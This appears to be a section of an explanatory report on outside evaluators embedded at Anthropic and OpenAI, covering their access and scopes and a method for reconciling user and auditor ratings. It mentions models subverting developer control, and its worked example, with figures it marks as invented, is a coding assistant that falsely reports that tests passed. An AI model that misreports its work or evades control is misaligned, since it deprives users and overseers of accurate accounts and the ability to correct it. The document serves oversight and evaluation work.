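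### What embedded evaluators can see

Outside evaluators have usually worked with little access, information or time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). They have also worked in separate settings. OpenAI describes its independent lab testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods, so a difference between two teams' findings could come from the teams or from their tests. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun placing outside evaluators inside their companies, which could in principle let several observers see the same behaviour.

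At Anthropic, the evaluators with the most access come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls their access employee-like. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

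Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

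| Assessor | Agreed scope | Stated length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developers' control in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks |
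| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not given |

Under these scopes, each assessor largely fills a separate column of the grid. Apollo and METR are the most likely to overlap. METR can sample checkpoints and transcripts from the one training run, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive results from training runs and can query checkpoints. But the published terms do not state that both will see the same run. Transluce examines how well OpenAI observes its models, which could reveal errors in OpenAI's evaluations without giving a second opinion on what the models did.

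OpenAI could cheaply link Apollo's and METR's ratings by giving both the same few hundred transcripts to rate. This sample could be part of the agreed scope, one of seven design questions that GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses. GovAI also recommends continuous assessment, which would help evaluators notice version changes that a six-week visit could miss.

Neither arrangement clearly gives the assessors access to ordinary users' conversations. Anthropic withholds customer data, and OpenAI's examples of what assessors may see do not include customers' conversations. If METR disagreed with Claude's users, it could re-rate their conversations only if the users supplied them.

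METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides a link between companies because it covers internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR were equally harsh on all four, the harshness would cancel out in a comparison between them, but detecting a slant towards one company would take a second observer who had seen the same models.

The assessors' public reports are also a filtered sample of what they see. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly, which will help readers judge what is missing. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher's complaint that no assessor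 can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

### An order of work

Suppose users of a coding tool flag 12 in 100 sessions because the assistant said tests had passed when they had not, while an outside auditor who works through the API flags 4 in 100. (All figures in this example are invented.) The evaluator can start with the check that takes the least work and stop when the evidence answers the question. If the fault is dangerous, though, one verified case is enough reason for the developer to act, whatever the rate.

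The evaluator finds out which build, settings and dates lie behind each report. If the users had a build with a known fault that never affected the API, the evaluator can stop and conclude that the reports describe different versions and do not contradict each other, because the auditor could not have seen the fault. If the versions differ but nobody has found a fault, the evaluator can conclude only that the reports describe different versions and that the behaviour may or may not have changed between them. In that case, or if the versions are the same, the evaluator continues investigating.

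To **exchange a sample of transcripts**, the evaluator draws 500 sessions at random from each setting and has both a panel of users and the auditor's team rate all 1,000 without knowing the source. Suppose the users flag 12% in both settings and the auditor flags 4% in both. If a difference of 4 points between the settings would be too small to matter, the evaluator can stop and write, "On the same transcripts, users flagged 8 points more than the auditor (95% interval 6 to 10), which accounts for the original gap. Neither found a difference between the settings, but a difference of up to 4 points by the users' standard remains possible." Deciding whose standard is right would require correct labels, which the test logs could supply here. If the users and auditor largely agree on the shared transcripts, their standards do not explain the gap, and the evaluator continues investigating.

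To re-run the disputed cases, the evaluator takes 200 requests from disputed sessions and runs each once in the coding tool and once through the API, using the same model version. The evaluator then checks each claim against the test logs. If false claims appear in 30% of runs in the tool and 12% through the API, the evaluator can stop and write: "Given the same requests, the system made false claims 18 percentage points more often in the coding tool than through the API (95% interval 10 to 26), so its behaviour depends on the setting." Because the requests came from disputed sessions, these rates do not describe ordinary use.

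If the dispute is about a single incident and the fault does not recur in 60 runs, the conclusion should be: "We did not reproduce the fault. Its rate under the conditions we tested is probably below 5%, but we could not restore the original files and memory, so the report may still be accurate."

If the developer needs to know how common the fault is, experts label an audit sample of sessions chosen at random from each setting. Before labeling starts, the evaluator fixes the sample size and the smallest difference that would matter. With 1,000 sessions per setting and fault rates of 5% and 3%, the evaluator can write, "False claims were 2 points more common in coding-tool sessions than in API sessions (95% interval 0.3 to 3.7). Differences in what users asked may explain part of this." If the interval includes both zero and differences that would matter, the evaluator should write that the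 sample is too small to show whether the settings differ by an amount that matters.

**A latent model should be fitted only if the grid supports it.** The model is for questions about systems in general, such as how far users' and auditors' views of a system coincide. It needs about 100 systems from many developers, and observers who have rated the same systems. Separating context from slant also requires a crossed grid. Without one, the strongest conclusion a good result can support is: "Across 120 systems, the auditor's scores predicted 25% of the reliable variance in users' scores. The remaining variance combines real behaviour in the product, users' slants and the limits of the auditor's view."

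If nobody can exchange transcripts, re-run the requests or label a sample, the evaluator should report the disagreement without attributing it to a cause: "Users flagged 12% of sessions and the auditor flagged 4%. Each saw a different setting, so we cannot tell from these data whether the system behaved differently or the observers applied different standards."
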